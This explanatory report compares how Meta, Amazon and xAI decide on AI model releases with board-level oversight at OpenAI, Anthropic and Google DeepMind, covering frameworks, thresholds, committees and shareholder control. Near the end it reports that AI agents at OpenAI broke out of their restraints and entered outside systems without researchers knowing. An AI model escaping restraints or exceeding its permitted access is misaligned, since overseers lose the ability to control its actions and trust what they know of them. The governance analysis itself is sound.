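# Who decides on AI model releases at Meta, Amazon and xAI, and how their boards compare with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

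## Release decisions, safety frameworks and the role of a board

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they test those models for severe risks and what they do with the results. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* leaves the decision to "senior leadership", and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) names no decision-maker. None of the three frameworks gives the board of directors a say in release decisions.

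### How a company reaches a release decision

A release decision is a company's choice to make a model available to outsiders. The company can run the model as a service, which it can later restrict or switch off, or publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Anyone can download and keep published weights, so the company cannot take that kind of release back.

The process starts with testing the most a model can do, so testers often use a version that has no safeguards yet. Amazon lists automated benchmarks, attempts by specialists to draw dangerous output from the model, and "uplift studies", which are controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools such as internet search.

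The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for safeguards before release. A model reaches Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company trains it to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, tightens security around its weights, and then tests it again.

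Companies then assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes a second threshold for this stage, which separates models that are safe enough with their safeguards from those that are not. The companies word this threshold loosely. Amazon asks whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risk, and OpenAI asks whether they "sufficiently minimize" it. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the past failure rates of components, but AI developers have little such history and rely mostly on qualitative judgement.

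Developers also have to choose a baseline. They can measure a model's risk against a fixed standard, or count only what it adds to the risk from models already on the market. The second method lets a company respond to what its competitors do, but the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each developer adds a little risk and the total can climb without any of them exceeding a risk threshold. It matters who decides, because two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to release a model.

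Those who decide on a release can do more than approve or reject a model. At Meta, executives can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model. xAI reserves the option of limiting full functionality to trusted partners and government agencies.

### Boards, committees and controlling shareholders

Shareholders elect a board of directors to direct a company on their behalf. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company through managers. At a large listed company, most directors work elsewhere and meet several times a year. They cannot follow every product launch, so the board assigns particular subjects to committees of a few directors.

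The Abu Dhabi company G42 has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", but it is a committee of managers rather than a board of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists its members as the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Such a group may know far more about the model than any director does, but the chief executive is its members' boss, so they have less freedom than directors, at least formally, to vote against a launch that the chief executive wants.

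A board's power depends on who holds the shareholder votes. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide who sits on the board and can normally replace directors who resist. Some companies issue shares that carry extra votes, so this shareholder may own a much smaller part of the company than their share of the votes. Through a compliant board, they can also replace the chief executive, rewrite a committee's remit or dissolve the committee. If the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, the directors owe their seats to the person they are supposed to check. The law sets some limits, since directors have duties to the company and all its shareholders, and minority shareholders can sue. But those duties mainly protect investors, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not investors.

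Directors of an American company can ordinarily overrule management on any matter, including a model release, even if the company's framework leaves out the board. But Meta, Amazon and xAI have no published procedure that would bring a release to their directors in time for them to do so.

### Four powers over a release

"Oversight" can mean almost anything from reading a summary to stopping a launch. Four powers make the comparison between companies more exact:

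- The power to be informed. The body receives test results or learns of the decision. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues examined in 2025, Anthropic's board received reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. So did the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees that elects a majority of that board.
- The power to review. The body can demand documents, question the managers and give its own opinion, though the managers remain free to go ahead.
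- The power to block. The body can stop a release or undo it. OpenAI's framework allowed its board to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The South Korean internet company Naver went further and gave the final decision to its board or a risk management committee.
- The power to appoint or remove the people who decide. This covers everything a company does, but it is slow and blunt. A board that dislikes one release has to be ready to lose an executive over it.

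A body can hold one of these without the others, but some are of little use alone. Directors with the power to block a release will rarely use it if they learn about releases from the press. If a model runs as a service, a board can still limit the harm by reversing the decision a week later. Reversal is useless once a model's weights have been published, so any check on an open-weight release has to come beforehand.

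### The yardstick from risk management

Older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance have had to decide who is responsible for a risk and who checks that person. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts their practices to AI developers. The paper comes from SaferAI, a research group that also grades companies' frameworks. The parts that bear directly on release decisions are risk owners, board-level oversight and audit.

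A risk owner is the person personally responsible for managing one risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Campos and colleagues describe the role more than they argue for it, but its purpose is fairly clear. When several teams each handle part of a risk, each can assume that another team is managing all of it. Campos and colleagues want risk owners to be senior managers who follow clear rules for go/no-go decisions. They also want a separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, who challenges those managers but makes no risk decisions. They argue that without this executive, deadlines and performance targets are likely to take priority over safety.

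Board-level oversight guards against a related failure, in which senior management as a whole pursues short-term results and neglects risk. Boards usually assign this oversight to an audit or risk committee, and American law has required listed companies to have an audit committee since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Campos and colleagues also accept a body outside the board that does the same job, and give Anthropic's trust as an example.

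In an audit, people independent of the teams involved test whether the safeguards and procedures work. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular checks, risk management can "become purely performative". To stay independent, internal auditors report to the board's audit committee and not to the managers whose work they inspect. Outside auditors can supply technical knowledge that internal auditors lack.

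The scheme is a sensible standard, but it fits AI companies imperfectly. The case for board oversight assumes that directors take a longer view than managers. That seems reasonable where managers worry about the next quarter and directors can dismiss them, but much weaker where the chief executive controls the votes. A legally required audit committee can also spend its time on accounts and legal compliance and never look at a model, so only a body whose stated task includes the safety of AI models counts as a board-level safety body.

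### Why the frameworks exist

The earliest frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, including Amazon, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, commits the companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to release a model only if the residual risk stays below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

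The signatories committed themselves only to "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", without saying who should make that judgement, and the text contains no penalties. The commitments did lead companies to write safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 and found some provision for accountability in every framework.

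California then made publication a legal duty through Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it.

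The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects on which a company must describe its approach. One is "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." Another concerns releases directly and covers "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". Nothing in the act requires the company to name who decides on deployment. A California State Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

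The act gives the board no role in releases either, and mentions directors only in its rules on whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who work on severe risks report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Of the four powers, this gives directors only a narrow power to be informed. Because reports can be shared quarterly, a director could learn of an employee's warning about a model months after its release.

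If a company's framework says that a particular executive must approve every release, California may be able to enforce that commitment. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to stay vague about who approves releases, though it is hard to say how strong a reason, because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it remains unclear what would legally count as a breach. The act does make it harder to change a framework quietly, since the company must publish and justify any material modification within 30 days of making it.

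The law has influenced what companies have published since. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, the day before the act took effect, and declares compliance with it. The governance section of xAI's current version repeats the statute's phrase about internal governance practices almost word for word. OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept its older framework as the basis for its own practice.

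The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, is more specific about who should do what. A company can satisfy the code's measure on responsibilities by giving oversight to a board-level committee or another suitable independent body, ownership of risks to executives, monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products, and assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit. The measure asks the board-level body to oversee the company's risk procedures but does not require that it be able to block a release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also choose other ways to comply with the EU's AI Act.

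## What the frameworks of Meta, Amazon and xAI say about who decides

Meta's current framework dates from 7 April 2026 and names two executives' posts. Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, refers to an undefined group of executives. xAI's current version took effect on 30 June 2026, and neither it nor any earlier version identifies a manager or group of managers who make the release decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lack "clear decision authority", and all three companies leave such gaps.

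### Meta

In its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta (2025) promised to involve "senior decision-makers" throughout development and release. It gave "a leadership team" the power to approve a model but did not say who was on that team.

The second version, retitled the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, ends with a change log in which Meta lists the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as "responsible decision-makers". Meta's teams first test a model, typically without its safeguards, and the two executives then assign it one of three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, or critical. The level determines which security measures Meta must have in place before it can consider a release. Once the safeguards are ready, research and product teams review the residual risk, joined by reviewers from other disciplines "as needed", and the two executives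 then decide whether to release the model.

Meta's framework is inconsistent about whether the Director can approve a release without the Chief AI Officer. Under section 2.1.3, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director may approve a model or send it back for more work. Under section 2.3, the Director carries out the whole process, but a release needs "the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Section 2.1.3 refers readers to section 2.3, so Meta probably means that the Director can send a model back but cannot release it alone. On either reading, the Chief AI Officer can release a model that the Director considers unsafe. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and controls the staff, money and computing power for risk work, although the framework requires these to be sufficient.

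Meta's Chief AI Officer and the Director, who make release decisions, also oversee much of what might otherwise check them. They confirm changes to the framework. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Every report will go to both of them, even if it concerns one of them, and to an "internal governance function" that does not make release decisions. This function periodically reviews risk management and checks product teams' compliance, but Meta does not disclose who runs it or whom it answers to.

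Meta mentions its directors in one sentence, where it writes that the board "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance" and credits this with "ensuring accountability across all lines of defense". "Lines of defense" is a risk-management term for successive layers of control, usually the teams that take a risk, the specialists who monitor them and the internal auditors. The sentence is about compliance across the whole company, and in it Meta does not assign the directors any task in assessing or releasing a model.

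Alexandr Wang is the Chief AI Officer. He took the new post in June 2025 and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the models, according to his profile on Meta's website, *Alexandr Wang*. He therefore approves the release of his own division's products. The commercial stakes are large, and Meta's chief financial officer has warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). Wang has also expressed concern about the technology in public, calling in November 2026 for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced systems, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control as superintelligence nears* (2026). Meta's framework does not name the holder of the second post, the Director of Alignment and Risk, so its readers cannot tell what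 that person's background is.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the second version of the company's framework as "more rigorous". That is fair for the thresholds. The main test for the two upper risk levels used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and it is now whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should reach those levels. Meta also changed its response at the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This change in responses is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 version also allowed work to continue once safeguards had reduced the risk. In both versions, the decision to proceed depends almost entirely on someone's judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

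Under Meta's framework, some models can reach users with less scrutiny. The framework covers a model if Meta trained it with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It also covers a model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. If Meta considers a modification immaterial, the modified model keeps the original's risk level. Meta can also try a new model on a small percentage of its users before full release. It promises a preliminary assessment if that model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than its predecessors, but does not specify who approves the trial. The general approval rule may apply because trials count as a form of deployment, but Meta says some of its requirements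 do not apply to every form of deployment.

### Amazon

Amazon requires executives to be involved only if a model exceeds one of the company's capability thresholds in an evaluation. The team that ran the evaluation must then report the result to senior leadership, specifically the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the plan for safeguards and the evidence that they work, and must approve them before release. It also reviews a second evaluation, of the model with its safeguards in place, "as part of a go/no-go decision".

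Amazon does not define "senior leadership". It could mean the three recipients, a wider group or the chief executive, and the framework has no rule for settling disagreements among them. The Chief Security Officer is potentially the most useful check, because that person does not run the team whose product is awaiting release. Meta's framework gives no comparable role to an executive outside the AI organisation. But Amazon guarantees only that the Chief Security Officer receives the report, and does not specify whether an objection would stop a launch.

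The framework lists posts rather than people, so a reorganisation can change who receives the report even if the text stays the same. In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president, would lead a new organisation combining the company's work on AI models, chips and quantum computing. That makes DeSantis the obvious first recipient. Stephen Schmidt was Chief Security Officer at the time. "Legal counsel" could be the company's most senior lawyer or a lawyer assigned to the product.

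Amazon requires much less for models below its thresholds. They still go through evaluation, but the results "will be reviewed during launch processes", and the company does not identify the reviewer. The thresholds are high. A model that gave a trained biologist substantial help, or gave a novice help that often failed, could fall below the threshold for weapons of mass destruction. It could then reach customers without any senior executive having to see the results.

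The evaluation team also has discretion over whether to report to executives. Amazon acknowledges that a single evaluation will usually not be enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, so the team has to combine several kinds of test into one judgement. If it concludes that the model falls just short, Amazon does not require a report. The reporting rule is also slightly unclear. Amazon requires safeguards for models that "meet or exceed" a threshold, but requires a report to executives only about an evaluation that "exceeds" one, though this difference may simply be loose drafting.

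Amazon's framework does not mention the company's board of directors. The framework is part of a company-wide responsible AI programme, which is meant to let the rest of Amazon see whether teams follow it. It does not give that programme any power over a launch. Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least once a year, but the text has no date or change log, so readers cannot tell from it whether a review has taken place.

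### xAI

xAI has published four versions in about sixteen months. xAI began with a draft in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. xAI (2025) issued that update on 20 August, as the *Risk Management Framework*. The next version, in which xAI (2025) adopted the present title, has 30 December as the date of its last update. xAI (2026) then rewrote much of the text for the version of 30 June. The table follows the provisions that come closest to controlling a release.

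| Version | Risk owners | Audits | Restricted biology and chemistry queries answered | Dishonest answers on the MASK test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Planned, for example one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyber and loss of control | None | No criterion | Placeholder, with 50% as an example |
| August 2025 | Yes, without a list of areas | None | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 |
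| December 2025 | Yes, with added duties | Periodic, by the risk owners | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 |
| June 2026 | Yes, under incident reporting | None; "legal and compliance reviews" | No number | No number |

xAI has never named its risk owners in the framework or given them authority over a release. The draft was the most specific, since it at least proposed dividing the work by type of risk. In December 2025 xAI made the owners responsible for "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". That was an odd assignment, because they would have been auditing work for which they were themselves responsible. The current version has dropped the audits. It keeps the risk owners, but mentions them only in the section on incidents, where their duties are to reduce risks and to watch for signs of trouble.

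The two numerical criteria could have limited a release whoever was in charge. The first required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions in a set about biology and chemistry, which xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and which also included harmless questions. The second was lenient, requiring a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

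For biology, the draft had instead proposed limits on a model's scores in tests of hazardous knowledge, with example figures that existing models already exceeded. The example limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills, was 15%, but according to the draft the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. Perhaps xAI intended the limit for models with safeguards in place. By August it had switched to counting how many restricted questions a model answers, which tests its safeguards more than its knowledge.

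xAI's benchmark thresholds were never absolute limits. In the draft, safeguards counted as adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds", but xAI had not yet set the thresholds and gave only example figures. When it adopted its two criteria in August, it removed that sentence and wrote that the need for safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. All three 2025 versions also allowed that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark.

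The June 2026 version no longer has that exception. xAI now commits to releasing a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. The wording is stricter, but xAI has published no measure of acceptable risk. It refers to "risk tiers" without defining them, and describes the final decision as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" without saying who makes it.

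xAI names no officer, committee or board in the governance section of its framework, and does not mention its board elsewhere in the document. It writes that it "maintains internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". Those practices include "managing risks across the lifecycle of our models" and the legal and compliance reviews.

The wording on emergencies has also weakened. The draft said xAI "would" temporarily shut a system down if leaving it running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, but since August 2025 the framework has said only that it "may". The 2025 versions also let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and protected them from retaliation. The current version lists "employee escalation" as a way to learn of incidents and mentions anonymous channels only as a tool for monitoring models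 already on the market. California's law requires anonymous reporting for some of these dangers regardless, but xAI's framework does not mention this.

### A model crosses a biological-weapons threshold

Suppose testers at each company find that a new model, without safeguards, would give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Meta has already dealt with a broadly similar finding. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), Meta rated a model as high risk before safeguards, judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released it.

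At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk would learn of the result because they have to assign the risk level. At Amazon, the senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel would receive a report if the evaluation team concluded that the model had exceeded the threshold. xAI writes of checking "whether a threshold has been reached" but has published no threshold for biological weapons since June 2026, so outsiders cannot tell what result would reach it. xAI promises to document the results of its assessments. A risk owner for biological weapons, if there is one, would presumably see them, but the framework does not require anyone to send them to an executive.

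Each company would then add safeguards and test the model again. Meta gives the most detail about what results would be enough, while Amazon sets no numerical threshold. One of Meta's illustrative criteria uses BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could support the development of biological weapons. The model should refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks designed to defeat its safeguards. Meta says it may require more where the danger is greater. xAI's old limit of 5% unsafe answers looks stricter than the 20% Meta's criterion allows without such attacks, but the two companies used different questions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

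Suppose the second round of results is borderline and the people involved disagree. At Meta, the Director could ask for more tests, but the Chief AI Officer could approve the model anyway. If Meta planned to publish the weights, its testers would also have to consider attackers who retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The same executives would decide, even though they could not undo the release. At Amazon, "senior leadership" could refuse to launch, but the framework does not specify whether the Chief Security Officer could overrule the senior vice president whose team built the model. At xAI, someone would have to determine that the risk was acceptable, but the framework does not specify whether that would be a risk owner, the head of the model team or the chief executive, or whether anyone else would have to agree.

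None of the three frameworks requires anyone to tell the directors about the result or the disagreement. Meta's preparedness report explains the company's tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but Meta promises to publish it only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Amazon also publishes its safety information in connection with a launch. Directors who relied on these documents could learn of the danger at the same time as the public.

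## What charters and filings show about safety oversight by boards

OpenAI is the only one of the six companies known to have a board committee whose stated task is AI safety, and that committee can stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but has no published power over individual models. At Meta and Amazon, committees that mainly deal with other subjects also cover AI. Google DeepMind relies on councils of managers, and Elon Musk holds voting control of SpaceX, xAI's parent company.

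Most of this information comes from proxy statements, which listed companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, and from other securities filings. These documents describe what each committee is supposed to do but not what directors discuss informally, so a board without a safety committee may still talk about model safety.

### Committees at Meta and Amazon

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes three standing committees, and Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) describes four. All seven consist of independent directors.

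| Company | Committee | Meetings in 2025 | Duties closest to AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Audit & privacy | 5, from June | Product compliance, including generative AI and cybersecurity |
| Meta | Compensation, nominating & governance | 6 | None listed |
| Meta | Risk & strategy | 2, from June | Technology and product development, as part of strategy |
| Amazon | Audit | 6 | Operational risk and legal compliance |
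| Amazon | Leadership Development and Compensation | 5 | None listed |
| Amazon | Nominating and Corporate Governance | 4 | Responsible AI development and AI governance |
| Amazon | Security | 2 | Security of Amazon's own systems, and data protection |

According to Meta's safety framework, the board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", a task that probably falls to its audit & privacy committee. The task is narrow because few laws limit models' capabilities, and a dangerous model could comply with all of them. The committee also oversees internal audit, so it could have auditors check whether Meta's executives followed the safety framework, though Meta mentions no such audit.

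The listed duties of Meta's risk & strategy committee are mostly about business strategy. On risk, it advises the board on how to balance growth against the company's "risk exposures". In a letter to shareholders, Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote that the board had overseen the development of frontier models, along with spending on staff and infrastructure. He discussed the safety of young users but not severe risks from models. Kimmitt can call a special board meeting and can add items to the agenda independently of Mark Zuckerberg, the chairman and chief executive. If he learned of a disputed release in time, he could use those powers to bring it before the directors.

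Amazon's nominating committee, which recruits directors and oversees sustainability, is also responsible for AI governance. In the past year it reviewed the company's approach to responsible AI, but Amazon does not mention any review of a particular model. The Security Committee has a more promising source of information because it receives reports from the Chief Security Officer, who must be told under Amazon's safety framework when a model exceeds a capability threshold. But the committee's job is to protect Amazon's systems, not to protect the public from Amazon's models, and it may report to the full board as little as once a year. Jonathan Rubinstein chairs the nominating committee and sits on the Security Committee, so he could connect AI governance with security.

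### Shareholder proposals

Amazon's shareholders voted on board oversight of AI in May 2025. One proposal asked for an independent assessment of whether the board and its committees were set up to oversee human rights risks from AI, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, an entry in an investor network's database. It won about 10% of the votes cast for or against, by the counts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025). A second proposal, for a report on how Amazon oversees the use of data in its AI products, won about 11%. Amazon said its current disclosures were sufficient, according to Pakistan Today's *Amazon shareholders reject all outside proposals at annual meeting*, though the article links that reply mainly to environmental proposals.

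Amazon's 2026 proxy statement contained no proposal on board oversight of AI. Shareholders rejected a non-binding proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reported that, before the meeting, five investor groups had urged shareholders to vote out four directors for keeping proposals off the ballot. All four were current or former members of the nominating committee, which is responsible for AI governance. Every director who stood won re-election.

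Meta's shareholders voted on two AI proposals in May 2026, both about data. One called for a yearly report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI, including risks to public welfare. The other, as quoted in PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, called for the board to oversee an assessment of how Meta uses people's conversations with chatbots to personalise advertising and content. Meta's board replied that its audit & privacy committee already oversaw these matters and that more reporting was unnecessary. The proposals won about 10% and 7% of the vote, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). A proposal on Meta's two classes of shares won 26%.

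Those percentages understate support among ordinary investors. Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and accounted for about two thirds of the votes present at the meeting. If every Class B vote went against the proposals, about 85% of the Class A votes cast supported the proposal on share classes, about 33% supported the data report and about 21% supported the chatbot assessment. These are upper limits, since any Class B votes in favour would lower them.

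Meta's AI proposals would probably have lost among Class A shareholders too, so Zuckerberg's control doesn't explain why they failed, though it can explain why Meta keeps its share structure. At Amazon, where every share has one vote, nearly nine in ten votes went against similar proposals. At these meetings, neither company's shareholders voted on whether directors should review the release of a dangerous model.

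### xAI and its parent company

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026, so SpaceX's directors have authority over anyone at xAI who decides on a release. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when the company filed to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, states that his Class B shares let him elect a majority of the board. He can also elect the other directors as long as he keeps a majority of the votes.

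Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of a nine-member board, as Echo Wang of Reuters reported in April 2026. Only Class B shareholders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. He controls those votes, so he could lose the posts only by voting for his own removal, as investors pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

SpaceX also chose "controlled company" status, which excuses it from having a majority of independent directors. It needs only a fully independent audit committee, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026). Business Reporter named the expected chairs of the audit committee and the compensation and nominations committee. Ira Ehrenpreis, the expected chair of the latter, is also a director of Tesla, which Musk also runs. No safety committee appears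 in these accounts. In a letter, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that the extra votes have no expiry date and end only when the shares change hands.

### OpenAI

At OpenAI, a release first goes to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which examines the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without waiting for the group. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. In its newer framework for regulators, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and to present material changes to that framework to the committee. OpenAI Ireland's separate board oversees these risks for EU purposes.

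OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and appoints its directors. The committee's legal position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general recorded that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed the release. Managers cannot remove this power by rewriting a company framework.

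Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. It "has the final say" on new models, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. This is accurate in that no manager can overrule the committee, but the committee may not vote on every release. Under the Preparedness Framework, management decides, and its decision stands unless the directors step in.

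Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether models could threaten people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He also advises the US government on AI, and in that role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

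### Anthropic

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law, and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If a promise about who decides on model releases appears only in the voluntary policy, California may have no power to enforce it.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, decided whether to release a model. Both are co-founders of the company. If a model needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Neither body had to approve the release, but the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

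The Trust's main power is to elect a majority of the directors, and no published document gives it a vote on individual model releases. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could urge the directors to stop it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, but the model could easily be released before the new directors took their seats.

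Anthropic's founders hold power alongside the Trust. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's stock market filing that month, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the Trust elects. The founders lose that vote once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Unlike Musk at SpaceX, they cannot vote out the board majority that the Trust has chosen. But the Trust's power can be amended, so its independence depends partly on who would have to agree to an amendment.

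### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 allowed general release of a model that had reached a capability threshold only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the safety case. It gave three examples of bodies that could approve the response to a dangerous capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. These are groups of managers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

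Google DeepMind's board-level oversight comes from the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement listed an audit and compliance committee, whose work includes data privacy and security, and committees for pay and leadership, nominations, and executive business between board meetings. It listed no AI safety committee. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

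This puts Google DeepMind closer to Meta and Amazon than to OpenAI. Its councils involve more people in the decision than Meta's framework does, including some safety specialists. That may well improve the decision, but every member works for the company that wants to launch the model. Voting control also resembles Meta's, except that neither of Google's founders is its chief executive.

### The six companies and the four powers

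The table shows what each company has published about its board or an equivalent body. Directors at all six could probably stop a release under their general authority, so the "Block" column records only a specific power to do so.

| Company | Be informed | Review | Block | Appoint or remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | General reports on AI compliance | General product compliance | None specified | Board, whose election Zuckerberg controls |
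| Amazon | General reports on AI governance | General approach to responsible AI | None specified | Board, elected with one vote per share |
| xAI | Nothing specific to releases | None specified | None specified | SpaceX's board, but only Class B votes can remove Musk |
| OpenAI | Committee can demand reports | Committee can review a release | Committee can halt a release | Foundation appoints the company's directors |
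| Anthropic | Board and Trust, before some releases (2025 policy) | None specified for a release | None specified | Trust elects most directors |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific to releases | None specified | None specified | Alphabet's board, whose election the founders control |

### Is a board-level safety body worth having?

The main argument for such a body is that the people who approve releases, such as Meta's Chief AI Officer, usually gain from them. An outside director would have much less to lose personally by asking for another month of testing.

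Stock exchange rules define "independent" directors as independent of management, but these directors can still profit when the share price rises. Amazon has share ownership guidelines for its directors and defines the board's primary purpose as building "long-term shareholder value". OpenAI's Foundation held about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so it also gains if products sell. Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly, which gives them a better claim to independence, but they have no vote on a release.

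A more serious difficulty is that directors rely on managers for information. Managers choose which tests to run and prepare the reports that directors read, and sometimes they do not know the facts either. According to Ammon News, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. A committee could not have learned of that by questioning those researchers. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the same standard would help directors. A committee that could hire its own evaluators would depend less on management's account.

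Scheduling would also make it hard for a full board to review every important model. Meta's full board met eight times in 2025, but to do these reviews it would have to meet whenever a model's tests finished.

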